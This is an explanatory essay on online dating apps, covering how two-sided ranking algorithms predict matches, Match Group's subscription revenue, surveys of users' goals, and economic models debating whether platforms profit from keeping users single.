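# When a Platform's AI Objective Conflicts with Users' Stated Goals: Evidence from Online Dating

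## How dating apps choose whom to show and how they earn money

Online dating is the use of websites and phone apps to find romantic or sexual partners. Users publish a profile, usually some photographs and a few lines of text, and look through other people's profiles, while software chooses which profiles appear and in what order. In a January 2026 survey of 2,012 U.S. adults by the polling firm SSRS (2026), 37% had used online dating at some time and 6% were using it at the time. Among those under 50, a little over half had used it. Tinder is the most widely used app, and 48% of people who have ever dated online have tried it. It started in 2012 and popularized swiping right to like a profile and left to pass it over.

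Most dating apps are free to join, and the companies depend on the minority of users who pay for extra features. These users pay only while they are using the app, but many of them joined hoping to meet someone and stop needing it.

### From a profile to a relationship

Suppose that Mia joins an app to find a long-term partner. The app shows her Tom's profile, and she likes it. Nothing more happens until Tom opens the app, comes across her like and likes her back. The two now have a match, which means that each has liked the other and they can exchange messages. One of them writes, and the other answers or doesn't. If the conversation goes well they meet for a date, and after some number of dates they may become a couple. When two users leave the platform together as a couple, they have formed a lasting pairing. (The research literature is untidy here. Theory papers often use "match" for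 the lasting pairing, and some applied papers use "date" for the mutual like, although at that point nobody has met anybody.)

The company logs which profiles appeared on Mia's screen, which ones she liked, when she opened the app, who liked her back and how many messages followed. It has much less data on what happens next, because people who get on well swap phone numbers and carry on elsewhere. The company learns about a date or a relationship only if somebody reports it. Otherwise, a lasting relationship appears in the logs only as two inactive accounts, and accounts become inactive for many other reasons.

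Companies therefore rely on proxies, which are measurable quantities that stand in for the outcome somebody wants. Match Group, the American company that owns Tinder, counts "Sparks", its term for users who have had a conversation that goes back and forth at least six times. It also tracks the percentage of users who get a Spark in a given period, and it considers the Spark "a strong proxy for real connection". A Spark comes after a match but before any meeting in person.

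### How a two-sided ranking works

A dating app has to predict whether two people will like each other, because the person it recommends can turn the user down. A film service only has to predict whether the viewer will like the film. Computer scientists call the dating app's problem reciprocal, or two-sided, recommendation.

Sekiya, Otani and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Predictive Models into Two-Sided Recommendations*, describe how CoupLink, a Japanese service with more than 1.5 million cumulative users, handles it. Five things have to happen before a match: the platform recommends B to A, A logs in, A likes B, B logs in, and B likes A back. The platform controls the first. For the other four, statistical models trained on past behaviour predict a probability, and the system multiplies them:

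chance of a match = (A logs in) × (A likes B) × (B logs in) × (B likes A back)

The system repeats the calculation for every possible partner, sorts the results and shows A a fixed number of people from the top of the list. In machine learning terms, the algorithm's objective is the expected number of matches, the quantity its engineers set it to maximize. Other companies have chosen different objectives, and Tinder has changed its own.

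An example with invented numbers shows why an app has to consider both people's tastes. The example has two candidates for Mia and leaves out logins for now.

| Candidate | Chance that Mia likes him | Chance that he likes her back | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom | 60% | 5% | 3% |
| Sam | 30% | 40% | 12% |

A system that ranked profiles only by Mia's taste would put Tom first, and she would probably like him and get no like in return. Sam is half as likely as Tom to appeal to her, but she is four times as likely to match with him.

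When logins are included, if Tom opens the app every day and Sam only one day in five, Sam's 12% falls to 2.4% and Tom returns to the top. Mia's own login rate multiplies both numbers equally, so it cannot change their order. People who are on the app constantly therefore rise in other people's lists just because they log in more. The formula doesn't include anything that happens after the match, so a man who never writes to his matches scores as well as one who would meet them for a date.

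Multiplying the four numbers also causes what economists call congestion. The same few people, who are attractive to many, often online and generous with likes, rank at the top of many users' lists. On CoupLink, men send most of the first likes, so congestion mostly affects women. A woman with twenty new matches in a day cannot pursue them all, and most of the twenty men have gained little. Sekiya and colleagues call a match "only an intermediate outcome" and propose giving it less weight when a person has many. To keep the arithmetic simple, they assume that someone with several matches on one day picks one at random to take further. If a person can expect μ matches that day, each counts for (1 − e^−μ)/μ of a full match. The numerator is the chance that the person has at least one match to pursue, and dividing by μ shares that chance among the expected matches. The weight is about 0.63 with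 one expected match and about 0.20 with five.

The researchers then built a ranking that caps how many likes or matches the system expects any one person to receive, and tested it on CoupLink's users in Kanto, the region around Tokyo, using two other regions for comparison. Likes rose, but across all recipients the chance of a match barely changed and messaging fell. The gains in matching became statistically significant only after the researchers excluded the most crowded 0.1% of their observations, each of which covered one recipient on one day. They argue that the recipients in these observations had drawn a disproportionate share of recommendations and likes but had very few conversations, so shifting attention away from them lowered the totals with little harm to anyone. That seems plausible, but it makes the overall benefit of the new ranking less certain than the benefit to the other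 99.9%. The crowding itself is hard to dispute, and it means that an algorithm can do very well on predicted matches in cases where hardly anyone ends up talking.

### Where the money comes from

Dating companies earn the most from subscriptions, followed by single purchases and then, far behind, advertising. Subscriptions usually last from one week to six months and unlock a bundle of features; on Tinder these include unlimited likes and a list of the people who have already liked you. Single purchases include a "boost", which promotes the buyer's profile for a limited time, and a "super like", which signals special interest to one person. Match Group's *Form 10-K*, the annual report it files with the US securities regulator, lists 2025 revenue of $3,415 million from users and $72 million from other sources, nearly all of it advertising. Users therefore supplied about 98% of the total, whereas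 a social network would earn mainly from advertisers.

Many paid features help users in the early stages by letting them send more likes, showing their profile to more people, or letting them message someone before matching. *Swipe Right to Pay* (2026), a report by Groundwork Collaborative, an advocacy group that wants tighter regulation of the industry, lists current US prices. Tinder Plus costs $24.99 a month and Tinder Platinum $49.99. Hinge, another Match Group app, sells three "roses" for $9.99. Users get one free rose a week and need a rose to contact anyone in a separate feed of especially promising profiles. None of these charges depends on whether the buyer finds a partner.

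Match Group's accounts show what an average payer spends.

| Match Group brands, 2025 | Payers (millions) | Revenue per payer per month | Revenue from users ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tinder | 9.0 | $17.20 | 1,863 |
| Hinge | 1.8 | $31.97 | 691 |
| Match, Meetic, OkCupid, Plenty of Fish and smaller brands | 2.3 | $21.69 | 594 |
| Pairs and Azar (mainly Asia and the Middle East) | 1.1 | $21.10 | 267 |
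| All | 14.2 | $20.09 | 3,415 |

Match Group's number of payers has been falling, from 15.6 million in 2023, but revenue has held roughly steady because those who remain pay more. In the third quarter of 2026, the company had 13.8 million payers, 5% fewer than a year earlier, and earned $21.19 a month per payer, according to FinancialContent's *Match Group’s (NASDAQ:MTCH) Q3 2026 earnings results* (2026).

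The share of users who pay is less certain. Groundwork Collaborative estimates that more than a quarter of the single Americans who use dating services pay for them, at about $19 a month, which is close to Match Group's own average. It also reports that Match Group has 82 million monthly users, so the company's 14.2 million payers would be roughly 17% of its users. The two estimates cover different populations, and Match Group counts some payers twice because it cannot tell when one person pays on two of its apps. These figures support only a rough range of between a sixth and a quarter.

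Attracting users is also expensive. Match Group spent $626 million on sales and marketing in 2025, or 18% of revenue. It bases its advertising spending on the income it expects from each paying user over several years, and it acknowledges that this spending nearly always loses money in the period when it occurs. The company therefore has a financial reason to care about retention, the share of users still active after a given time. The first business risk it describes to investors is failing to keep existing users, add new ones or turn them into paying users.

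Match Group owns Tinder and Hinge, which had 25% and 18% of the market in 2025 by Groundwork Collaborative's figures, while its largest rival, Bumble, had 24%. Match Group describes the industry as competitive, with "no single, dominant brand globally", but that description doesn't address how many brands one company owns.

### What users are looking for

Whether long retention is bad for users depends on what they came for. SSRS's *The Public and Online Dating 2026* (2026) asked the 772 people in its sample who had ever used a dating site or app what their main reason was for using one. Most (58%) wanted an exclusive romantic partner, while 20% wanted something fun or interesting to do, 8% wanted casual sex, 4% wanted platonic company, 4% wanted a boost to their self-esteem, 3% wanted non-exclusive partners and 1% wanted to cheat on a partner.

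SSRS found that users in every major demographic group most often named finding an exclusive partner as their main reason for using dating apps. This was the main reason for 62% of users who are not LGBTQIA+ and 49% of those who are. Men named casual sex more often than women did (12% vs. 2%), and women named fun more often than men did (24% vs. 17%).

So about four users in ten were not mainly trying to find one person and leave. Someone who enjoys browsing or wants a succession of casual partners can stay on an app for years and be well served by it. A company that pushed every user to leave early would fail these people.

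I would not rely on the exact split, because 44% of the respondents had last used an app more than five years earlier and only 15% were using one at the time. Most were recalling a past motive, and people who ended up married may well remember having wanted marriage. An earlier survey by the Pew Research Center, which Global News reported in 2023, covered current and recent users and let them give several reasons. In that survey, 44% wanted a long-term partner, 40% casual dating, 24% casual sex and 22% new friends. A lasting relationship is the most common aim in both surveys, but Pew's figures suggest that many people arrive with more than one aim or have not made up their minds.

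Half of the people in the SSRS sample who had used a dating app had at some time been in a committed relationship with someone they met that way. The survey did not cover how long they had searched or whether a different ranking would have helped them find a partner sooner.

For users like Mia, success means leaving the app, and when she leaves with Tom the company loses two people who might have paid. Some critics believe that platforms profit from keeping people single and build their products accordingly. Others argue that good matching is profitable because couples who met on an app are its best advertisement. Motives may also matter less than either side supposes, because companies optimise what they can measure, and nobody can measure or predict a lasting relationship very well. The question is how much of the gap between what users say they want and what the algorithms are designed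 to optimise comes from the way the companies earn their money, and how much would remain if they earned it differently.

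## The view that platforms profit when users stay single

Someone who pays monthly for a dating app stops paying when they find a partner, so the company earns more the longer the search lasts. If Mia pays about $32 a month, the average for Hinge's payers, and meets Tom after nine months instead of three, Hinge takes in about $192 more from her, and the same from Tom if he subscribes too. When they leave, the app also loses two profiles that might have kept other subscribers interested.

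Critics often aim this argument at Hinge because its slogan is "designed to be deleted". A writer in Dazed asks how that can be true of a business like Hinge's, and objects that dating apps have copied social media's infinite scroll, a feed that never runs out. The blog post *3 Reasons Hinge ISN'T 'Designed to be Deleted'* gives "Hinge makes money by keeping you single" as its first reason.

A dating app could end up with a ranking that prolongs people's searches even if nobody at the company intended it. This could happen if engineers made subscription income the algorithm's objective, or tested several versions of the app and kept whichever earned the most.

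One objection to this view is that an app could charge more if it found people good partners quickly, because they would value it more. If Mia would pay $500 to meet Tom next week, Hinge has no reason to delay the match to keep collecting $32 a month.

Economists have had the same argument about planned obsolescence, the practice of making products wear out early so that customers have to buy them again. Bulow (1986), in *An Economic Theory of Planned Obsolescence*, shows that a monopolist wants its goods to have uneconomically short lives. He starts from the objection that rational customers pay only for the service they expect from a product, so a company that shortens the life of its light bulbs should lose on the price whatever it gains in repeat sales, and he shows that this reasoning is incomplete.

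Dating apps also resemble businesses that connect shoppers with stores. Hagiu and Jullien's *Why Do Intermediaries Divert Search?* (2007) studies such businesses and uses the term "search diversion" for making consumers search more than they would like. For example, a shopping centre might put its most popular shop at the far end. In the published version (2011), one motive for diversion is that it raises revenue per visit, although it also deters some visitors.

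So the simple argument also requires that something prevent the company from charging what a good introduction is worth. Two recent economic models of dating platforms suggest what that could be, and each describes a different way of keeping customers.

### Introducing people who will turn each other down

Gieselmann (2025), in *(Mis-)Matchmaker*, models a platform that has no competitors and knows how desirable each user is. The market has two sides, such as men and women, and each user has a desirability number that everyone agrees on. When two people form a lasting pair, each gets a benefit equal to the product of their numbers. Desirable people therefore benefit most from a desirable partner, and the total benefit is highest when people pair off with their equals, which is called assortative matching.

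At the start of each period, every user has a small chance, δ, of dropping out, perhaps because they have met someone elsewhere. Those who remain pay a fee, s, and the platform introduces each of them to one person. If both accept, they leave together; otherwise, both can come back in the next period and pay again. The platform chooses the fee and the probability that each kind of user meets each other kind, and it commits to both in advance.

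Users accept an introduction if the pairing is worth more to them than carrying on searching. Suppose that a user will accept only one kind of partner, worth v, and has a chance p in each period of meeting one who also accepts. Then

value of carrying on = (1 − δ)(p × v − s) / (δ + (1 − δ) × p)

The numerator is what the user expects to gain in one period, and the denominator is the chance that the search ends in that period. The formula treats dropping out as worth zero. The platform controls p, so it can make continuing to search look better or worse.

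Gieselmann studies the steady state, in which as many people leave in each period as arrive. The number of users equals the number of arrivals per period divided by each user's chance of leaving. If 100 people arrive in each period and each user has a 50% chance of leaving, the platform has 200 users. If that chance falls to 25%, it has 400. The company collects a fee from every active user in every period, so it earns more if people leave more slowly.

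Gieselmann assumes that the platform introduces everyone to someone in every period when it can, because an app with nothing to show would lose people's attention. The platform can therefore delay matches only through introductions that fail, and the easiest way to produce one is to introduce a desirable person to a less desirable one. The less desirable person would accept, but the other refuses because they expect to meet someone better soon, so both stay on the platform and pay again.

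A platform trying to prolong Mia's search would leave Tom near the top of her list even if he were likely to turn her down, whereas CoupLink's ranking would move him down. Gieselmann points out that this tactic has no equivalent in shopping, because a store never refuses a customer who wants to buy.

### An example with two kinds of user

Suppose high types have a desirability of 2 and low types have a desirability of 1. A pairing of two high types is worth 4 to each, a mixed pairing is worth 2 to each, and a pairing of two low types is worth 1 to each. The fee is 0.5 per period, and users have a 5% chance of dropping out each period. For every 100 low types who arrive on each side of the market, about 46 high types arrive.

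Under assortative matching, everyone meets an equal in the first period, accepts and leaves. The company collects one fee from each person who hasn't already dropped out, an average of 0.475 per arrival.

To earn more, it can make the high types wait for each other, but only up to a point. They refuse low types, who are worth 2 to them, only if carrying on is worth at least 2. With v = 4, the value of carrying on is exactly 2 when high types meet each other about 30% of the time:

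0.95 × (0.303 × 4 − 0.5) / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.303) ≈ 2

If the platform went below 30%, high types would start to settle for low types, and the company would lose two customers each time one did.

High types always refuse low types, so the best match a low type can hope for is another low type, worth 1. Low types will pay 0.5 per period only if their chance of meeting another low type is at least 50%.

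The figure of 46 high types arises because each meeting between a high type and a low type counts for both groups, so the platform can't set the number of these meetings separately for each group. With 46 high types for every 100 low types, the platform can push both groups to their limits at once. With fewer high types, it has to treat low types better than it would like. Gieselmann finds that with somewhat more high types, the platform gets them to sometimes accept low types, which produces mismatched couples as well as delay.

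At these limits, a high type has about a 34% chance of leaving each period and pays 1.41 on average before leaving, about three times as much as under assortative matching at the same fee. A low type pays 0.90, nearly twice as much. About 15% of high types drop out before they find anyone, compared with 5% under assortative matching.

The platform also does worse than chance. High types make up about 42% of its users, so with random introductions they would meet each other 42% of the time instead of 30%. Matching people this badly requires information about who is desirable, so Gieselmann argues that giving a platform more data about its users can make matching slower and less accurate. She treats random introductions as the case in which the platform has no information about its users, and proves that they are almost never the most profitable choice for a platform that has some.

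The company's income depends on what else it could have charged. The table shows its total income from 100 low types and 46 high types on one side of the market, and the average gain per high type after paying.

| Arrangement | Income per high type | Income per low type | Total income | Net gain per high type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equals meet at once; everyone pays 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 69 | 3.33 |
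| Many introductions fail; everyone pays 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.90 | 155 | 2.00 |
| Equals meet at once; everyone pays 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 139 | 2.85 |
| Equals meet at once; high types pay 4, low types pay 1 | 3.80 | 0.95 | 270 | 0 |

With failed introductions and a fee of 0.5, the company earns 155. If it matched everyone well, it could charge 1, the most a low type would pay to meet another low type, and earn 139. Failed introductions therefore bring in about 12% more. The gap is much larger if the fee is 0.5 in both cases, because good matching then earns only 69, but that comparison is less fair because a company that matched everyone well would charge more.

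If the company can charge each person whatever a good partner is worth to them, the advantage disappears. It then charges high types 4 and low types 1, introduces everyone to someone of the same type in the first period, and earns 270. This is a version of Bulow's starting objection that a company able to collect the full value of its product has no reason to spoil it. Users gain nothing from the perfect matching, because the fees equal what a partner is worth to them.

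In this example, charging everyone the same fee is enough to spoil the matching, but long searches also require something that keeps the fee low. If the company could set any single fee, it would earn more by charging about 1.46 and introducing every high type to a low type. Low types would pay this because 46% of them would get a partner worth 2. High types would accept their low-type partners because searching again would cost another 1.46 and bring them another low type. Total income would be just over 200. Nobody would search for more than one period, but no two high types would ever become a couple.

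### Why a platform might not just charge more

Gieselmann has three explanations for why real platforms don't charge large personal fees and match everyone at once.

The most direct explanation is that platforms can't charge each user what finding a partner is worth to them. They would need a different price for every level of desirability, but dating apps typically offer a few subscription tiers and charge everyone on a tier the same. Apple's app store also capped in-app purchases at $999.99. Traditional matchmakers charge more than ten times that, which suggests that some people value a partner at far more than an app can collect in one payment. Many users may also be unwilling to spend large sums online at once. I find this last obstacle the most convincing, because the prices that most people pay are nowhere near Apple's cap. Few users would pay an app $1,000 when they can't check in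 advance whether it will find them a partner.

In *Strategic Search Diversion, Product Affiliation and Platform Competition*, Hagiu and Jullien (2013) reach a similar result for shopping. Platforms that charge consumers for access have less incentive to divert consumers' searches than platforms that cannot or do not charge.

The second explanation is advertising. The more advertisements a platform shows, the less it earns from each additional unit of annoyance. A platform that matched everyone in one period would have to show all its advertising in that period, which would drive people away. It earns more by showing a few advertisements in each period and keeping people longer, provided they aren't too likely to drop out for other reasons. In an example with the same desirability values, and with low types outnumbering high types, Gieselmann finds that advertising can earn more than unlimited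 personal fees if advertising that causes a user 1 unit of annoyance brings in about 1.5 units of revenue. This may explain how a free app funded by advertising behaves, but it explains little about Match Group, which earns almost nothing from advertising.

The last explanation is overconfidence, and it applies even if the platform can charge each user a different fee. Suppose some low types believe they are high types and never learn otherwise. They refuse other low types, real high types refuse them, and they keep paying until they drop out. To make refusing low types worthwhile, the platform has to cut the high types' fee from 4 to about 1.89. It loses money on the real high types, who still meet each other at once, and recovers the loss from the overconfident users.

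With a 5% chance of dropping out, an overconfident user makes 19 payments on average, totaling about 36. The best partner this person could realistically have found was worth 1. Because each overconfident user pays so much, the platform doesn't need many of them. In the two-type example, Gieselmann's formula gives a threshold of just under 3% low types.

The evidence for this explanation is suggestive. Gieselmann cites research by Greitemeyer, who found that unattractive people tend to be unaware of it, and by Bruch and Newman, who found that most online daters contact people more desirable than themselves. But sending a message takes little effort, so someone who knows their chances are poor may still try. She also cites anecdotal reports that fewer than 10% of users bring in a disproportionate share of revenue, but heavy spenders may just be richer or keener. The least plausible assumption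 is that overconfident people never learn. A real user who had met only rejection for a year would probably lower their standards or delete the app, and either would reduce the company's gains.

Gieselmann has become more cautious about the result. An earlier version of the paper (Gieselmann, 2024) called assortative matching "strictly suboptimal" for the platform and gave only advertising and overconfidence as reasons why platforms use business models that conflict with their users' interests. The October 2025 version adds limits on pricing as a third reason. It also proves that assortative matching is the most profitable rule if the platform can charge each type of user as much as it likes. Anyone who cites the paper as proof that dating apps always profit from bad matches is relying on the earlier, stronger claim.

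### How well the model fits a real dating app

The strategy doesn't require much technology. The platform only has to predict who will turn down whom, not whether two people would be happy together. CoupLink already predicts rejections to increase matches.

Other assumptions are less realistic. Real users disagree about who is attractive, and a platform can't tell exactly how attractive each user is. Users in the model also know how the platform chooses introductions. High types keep searching because they correctly believe they have a 30% chance of meeting another high type in each period. Real users can't see how the platform chooses, so they might stay longer than they should out of misplaced hope, or give up too soon because a run of poor introductions convinces them that the app has nobody for them.

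The result depends heavily on how likely users are to give up, because the company gains less from making people wait if they are likely to leave anyway. If users had a 20% chance of dropping out in each period instead of 5%, the most the company could earn from a high type at a fee of 0.5 would fall from three times what it earned under assortative matching to about 1.7 times.

The assumption that the platform is a monopoly is also debatable. Gieselmann defends it by pointing to Match Group's many brands and to research by Dertwinkel-Kalt and colleagues, who found that users treat Tinder and Bumble as almost separate products. Still, Bumble has about a quarter of the market, and anyone unhappy with one app can install another for free. Wu, Zhang and Padmanabhan have modelled competing matchmakers.

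Gieselmann doesn't use data from any dating app, so her paper shows that a company could have a motive, not that any company acts on it. But her model makes a prediction that someone with access to an app's records could check. If a platform behaved like the one in her model, desirable users would see other desirable users less often than by chance.

### Couples who break up and come back

In Gieselmann's model, couples never return to the platform. *Search, Matching, and Online Platforms* (Antler, Bird and Fershtman, 2024) studies a platform that depends on couples who return. In both models, the platform has no competitors.

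In this model everyone is equally desirable, and what matters is how well two people suit each other. Each person's tastes are a point on a circle, and people who are close together are a good fit. The platform knows only whether the distance between two people is below some cut-off, and it introduces only pairs who are within it. A platform with better information has a smaller cut-off. Users meet these candidates at a steady rate, called the speed of search.

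When two people meet, they know only that they are within the cut-off. They leave the platform as a couple and learn how well they suit each other by spending time together. They quickly discover a bad fit but take longer to tell a good fit from a great one. Once they know, they either stay together for good or break up. If they break up, each can pay a fee to return to the platform.

New users join for free, so the company earns money only from people who come back. If φ is the fee and γ is the share of couples who stay together, its average income per user is

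φ × (1/γ − 1)

The expression in brackets is the average number of failed relationships before one that lasts. If half of all couples stay together, the average user has one failed relationship and pays the fee once. If the share rises to 60%, the average user pays 0.67 times, so the company loses a third of its income if the fee stays the same. If it falls to 40%, the average user pays 1.5 times.

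The company could try to make up for this with a higher fee, but it would also lose customers, because people put up with partners they would otherwise have left when coming back is expensive. Profit is therefore highest at a particular fee, and any change in the platform's technology affects profit through the share of couples who stay together.

Faster search raises profit without improving the partners people meet. It makes being single less of a burden because the next partner will come along sooner. People therefore become pickier, more couples break up, and more users come back and pay.

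Better information about fit lowers profit because the company loses repeat customers. The information has two opposing effects on whether couples stay together. People meet more suitable partners, so more couples have good reason to stay together. But people also become pickier, because they know they would meet someone more suitable if they went back. If their standards rose in line with the quality of their partners, the share of couples who stayed together wouldn't change. Antler and colleagues prove that standards rise by less than that, so more couples stay together.

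The platform would therefore pay to speed up search but not to learn more about who suits whom. It wouldn't even want to use all the information it already had. The authors think this fits the recent history of dating apps, which still show people huge numbers of unsuitable candidates despite great advances in machine learning. It may, but apps would do the same if nobody could predict suitability very well.

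Some changes that are good for the company also help users. If users are patient enough, faster search leads the company to lower its fee, so both sides gain. A higher break-up rate is not a sign of harm here either, because people leave partners when they have better prospects elsewhere. Users are harmed when the company has no reason to make improvements that would help them. Better information about fit would give users better partners and a lower fee, but it would cost the company money.

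In Gieselmann's model, users keep meeting people who turn them down or whom they don't want, and they take a long time to find a partner. In the model by Antler and colleagues, users find a partner soon enough but are too likely to be single again a few months later. Gieselmann's platform profits from learning more about its users because it can use the data to arrange introductions that fail, whereas the platform in the other model has an incentive not to learn more about who suits whom.

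The second model also depends on the company being unable to charge for good introductions, in this case because the first search is free. A user who meets the right person at the first attempt pays nothing. If the company could charge newcomers a separate entry fee that reflected how good its introductions were, it would have a reason to improve them. Antler and colleagues defend the assumption of a free first search by pointing to free trials, and most dating apps are free to join. But many people start paying during their first search, and the main model leaves out these payments.

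The authors also consider some other ways of earning money. If the platform sells advertising too, it earns something from every search, including the first, and their results still hold as long as this income is small. They also argue that monthly fees would lead to the same conclusions as a single fee for each return, because users care about the total they expect to pay, not how the company divides it. With monthly fees, however, faster search means fewer months of payment, so the company would have to raise the monthly price to earn the same from each search.

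Small changes in assumptions can reverse the conclusion. *Optimal Platforms for Search and Matching* (2025) also models a monopoly platform, but finds that the platform has no incentive to keep users unmatched longer, even if it collects fees only while they are unmatched.

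## The view that good matching is good business

Dating companies reject the idea that they gain from keeping people single. After users sued Match Group on Valentine's Day 2024, a spokesperson said the company strives to "get people on dates every day and off our apps" (Michigan Public, 2024). A spokesperson would probably say this even if it were false, but there are ordinary business reasons why it might be true.

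The most familiar reason is reputation. Couples who met on an app tell their friends, and some of the friends join. If Mia and Tom both subscribe to Hinge and meet after three months instead of nine, the company loses $192 from each of them. A new subscriber who stays for six months brings in the same amount, so the couple would have to attract two subscribers to make up the loss, or eight to twelve new users if between a sixth and a quarter of users pay. These users must also be people who would not have joined if Mia and Tom had met after nine months, since a couple who met later may recommend the app just as warmly. That is a lot of users for one couple to bring in, but strangers also hear about an app's good reputation, and every user who arrives through word of mouth saves the company some of what it spends on advertising.

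*Happier World with More Information*, an early model of matchmaking from 2001, finds only a "partial interest overlap" between a matchmaker and its members. Membership grows with the benefit each member keeps after paying the fee, so even a selfish matchmaker has a reason to put money back into the service. But at the most profitable point, the fee takes two-thirds of each member's benefit, and the total gain to everyone, including the matchmaker, is four-ninths of what it could be.

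An app also needs enough people on both sides. If women give up because they never meet anyone suitable, men have fewer women to meet and may leave too. This gives a company a strong reason to prevent discouraged exits, in which people leave because the app hasn't worked for them. But success exits, in which people leave because they have found a partner, also remove profiles from the app, so the need for users on both sides gives the company no reason to want those exits.

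People who get nothing from an app also stop paying for it. *Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness* (2026) proposes a ranking designed to keep users active, because maximizing total matches gives some users far more matches than others, and those who get few leave. A company that wants to keep its subscribers therefore has to get each of them some matches. But it doesn't have to get them a relationship, and someone who has a promising new match every month and never finds a partner may be its best customer.

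These arguments show that very bad matching is bad business, but they don't establish the much stronger claim that the most profitable app would match people as well as it could.

### A model in which the most profitable platform pairs equals

*Optimal Platforms for Search and Matching*, by Cole Wittbrodt of Columbia University, formally defends the stronger claim. As in Gieselmann's example, a monopoly platform serves high types, who are more desirable, and low types. This platform can't tell them apart, so it offers two plans, each with its own fee and mix of people to meet, and lets users choose. Users wait for meetings, accept or refuse the people they meet, and bargain over how to divide the value of a relationship. Couples break up at a constant rate and go back to searching.

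The main assumption is complementarity, which means that desirable people gain more than others from a desirable partner. In terms of couples,

value of a high–high couple + value of a low–low couple > 2 × value of a mixed couple

Gieselmann's example satisfies this condition. The partners' combined benefit is 8 in a high–high couple, 4 in a mixed couple and 2 in a low–low couple, so one high–high couple and one low–low couple have a higher total benefit (10) than two mixed couples (8).

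The platform chooses a mismatch rate, ε, which is the fraction of all users who are high types sent to meet a low type. This equals the fraction who are low types sent to meet a high type, because every such meeting has one of each. When ε is zero, users meet only their own type. With 30 high types and 70 low types, random introductions give an ε of 0.21.

Suppose a couple gets the values above each month it stays together, and partners turn up slowly enough that the chance to search among one's equals is worth a sixth of the couple's value. That chance is then worth 1.33 a month to a high type and 0.33 to a low type. The platform can charge low types the full 0.33. But if it charged high types the full 1.33, they would buy the cheap plan instead. They would meet only low types there, but they would do better than a low type, because a mixed couple has 4 to share and a low–low couple only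 2. Under Wittbrodt's formulas, this advantage is 0.40 a month. The platform has to leave high types at least that much, so the expensive plan can cost no more than 0.93.

The next table applies the same formulas to higher mismatch rates. The platform's income is what searching is worth to all 100 users, minus the discount it has to give the 30 high types.

| Introductions | Value of searching, all users | Discount per high type | Platform's income |
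|---|---|---|---|
| Equals only (ε = 0) | 63.3 | 0.40 | 51.3 |
| Halfway to random (ε = 0.105) | 59.8 | 0.46 | 46.0 |
| Random (ε = 0.21) | 56.3 | 0.52 | 40.7 |

Mismatch lowers the platform's income in two ways. It replaces some high–high and low–low couples with mixed ones, which are worth less on average, so users will pay less in total. It also puts some high types on the cheap plan. High types gain more than low types from meeting them, so the cheap plan becomes more tempting to the users the platform wants on the expensive one.

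An airline can make economy seats less comfortable to push business travellers into paying more, without changing business class. A dating platform can't make its cheap plan worse in the same way by changing who meets whom, because whenever it sends a low type to someone on the expensive plan, it also sends a high type to someone on the cheap one.

In some other versions of the model, high types refuse low types. Mismatch then wastes meetings and lengthens searches without producing mixed couples, as in Gieselmann's main example. Wittbrodt finds that this lowers income too.

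These fees continue while people are in a couple, so they are equivalent to a single payment on joining. Wittbrodt proves that pairing equals is still most profitable if the platform charges people only while they search, as most dating apps do. Low types pay everything they expect to gain from searching. If the platform makes them wait longer for a partner, it collects more monthly payments, but each month of searching is worth less to them, so the fee has to fall. The lower fee outweighs the extra payments because users are paying for relationships and the platform is producing fewer of them. Charging only single people doesn't change the high types' discount, since a high type on the cheap plan expects to make the same payments as a low type.

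### Who loses even in this model

Matching users of the same type is most profitable only among the users the platform chooses to serve. In the example, the cheap plan brings in 23.3 from the 70 low types and costs 12 in discounts to the high types, so it is worth offering. If half of the 100 users were high types, the plan would bring in 16.7 and cost 20, and the platform would earn more by excluding the low types and charging the high types the full 1.33. With these values, excluding the low types becomes more profitable once high types make up more than about 45% of users.

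In an extension of the model, the platform can also decide how often people on each plan meet someone. If high and low types refuse each other, a profit-maximizing platform gives high types meetings as fast as it can but may hold back low types' meetings. This makes the cheap plan less tempting to high types without affecting the expensive one, so here the platform can behave like the airline. Real apps do something similar when they limit how many likes users can send and sell unlimited likes to subscribers. However, these apps sort people by willingness to pay, and those who pay may not be the most desirable.

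The result can also fail if low types refuse one another because they are holding out for a high type. Wittbrodt's proof rules this out by requiring that

value of a low–low couple > 2x / (1 + x) × value of a mixed couple

where x is the rate at which suitable partners turn up, divided by twice the sum of the break-up rate and the rate at which users discount the future. When partners turn up quickly, x is large and low types can afford to be choosy.

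This condition is more demanding than it looks. A low–low couple is worth less than a mixed one, so x must be below 1. If users care almost as much about the future as the present, the average search must then last more than half as long as the average relationship. With couple values of 2 and 4, the search must last at least one and a half times as long as the relationship, and in the example above it lasts twice as long. Some people do spend that long searching, but an app that found most people a partner within a few months would often not meet the condition. The most profitable platform might still pair equals, but the theorem wouldn't guarantee it.

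Wittbrodt gives an example in which pairing equals isn't the most profitable policy. A low–low couple is worth 0.01, a mixed couple 0.5 and a high–high couple 1, and half of the users are high types. Pairing equals earns the platform 0.020 per user, serving only high types earns 0.042, and sending everyone to meet the other type nine times out of ten earns 0.065. With that last policy, low types refuse each other and stay single for longer, so high types more often find someone available. The platform's income rises, but total value falls by about 1% or more. These values are extreme, since a mixed couple is worth fifty times as much as a low–low one. In another example, with less extreme values, some mismatch raises the total value of all relationships by about 4%, so pairing equals isn't always best for users as a group either.

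### Why the two models disagree

Wittbrodt and Gieselmann both study a monopolist, two types of user and complementary values, and they reach nearly opposite conclusions.

| | Gieselmann | Wittbrodt |
|---|---|---|
| What the platform knows | How desirable each user is | Only which plan each user chooses |
| What it can charge | In the main case, one fee for everyone | A different fee for each plan, as high as users will pay |
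| Can couples share the value? | No, each partner's benefit is fixed | Yes, by bargaining |
| What happens to couples | They leave for good | They break up at a constant rate and return |
| Most profitable introductions | Many that fail or create mismatched couples | Equals only, among the users it serves |

Pricing explains most of the disagreement. Gieselmann's platform also pairs equals when its fees are unrestricted, but never when it serves both types for a single fee. If Wittbrodt's platform could offer only one plan, it would stop pairing equals too, because it couldn't tell its users apart and would have to introduce them at random. In the example, its income would fall from 51.3 to 40.7.

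Knowing who is desirable matters less than one might expect. Wittbrodt's platform works without this knowledge because people sort themselves when they choose a plan. The assumption about sharing probably matters even less. Wittbrodt chose it to suit the job market, where a firm and a worker can bargain over the wage, and thinks the model is easy to extend to couples who can't share.

Real apps are more like Gieselmann's platform than Wittbrodt's in how they set prices and what they know about users. They can see who receives the most likes, so they have a good idea of who is popular. Their plans differ mainly in features, and buying Tinder Platinum doesn't move anyone into a pool of more desirable people. Hinge's roses come closer to Wittbrodt's expensive plan, because they give buyers access to more promising people. But anyone can buy a rose, and unpopular users may have the most reason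 to, whereas in Wittbrodt's model only high types find the expensive plan worth its price.

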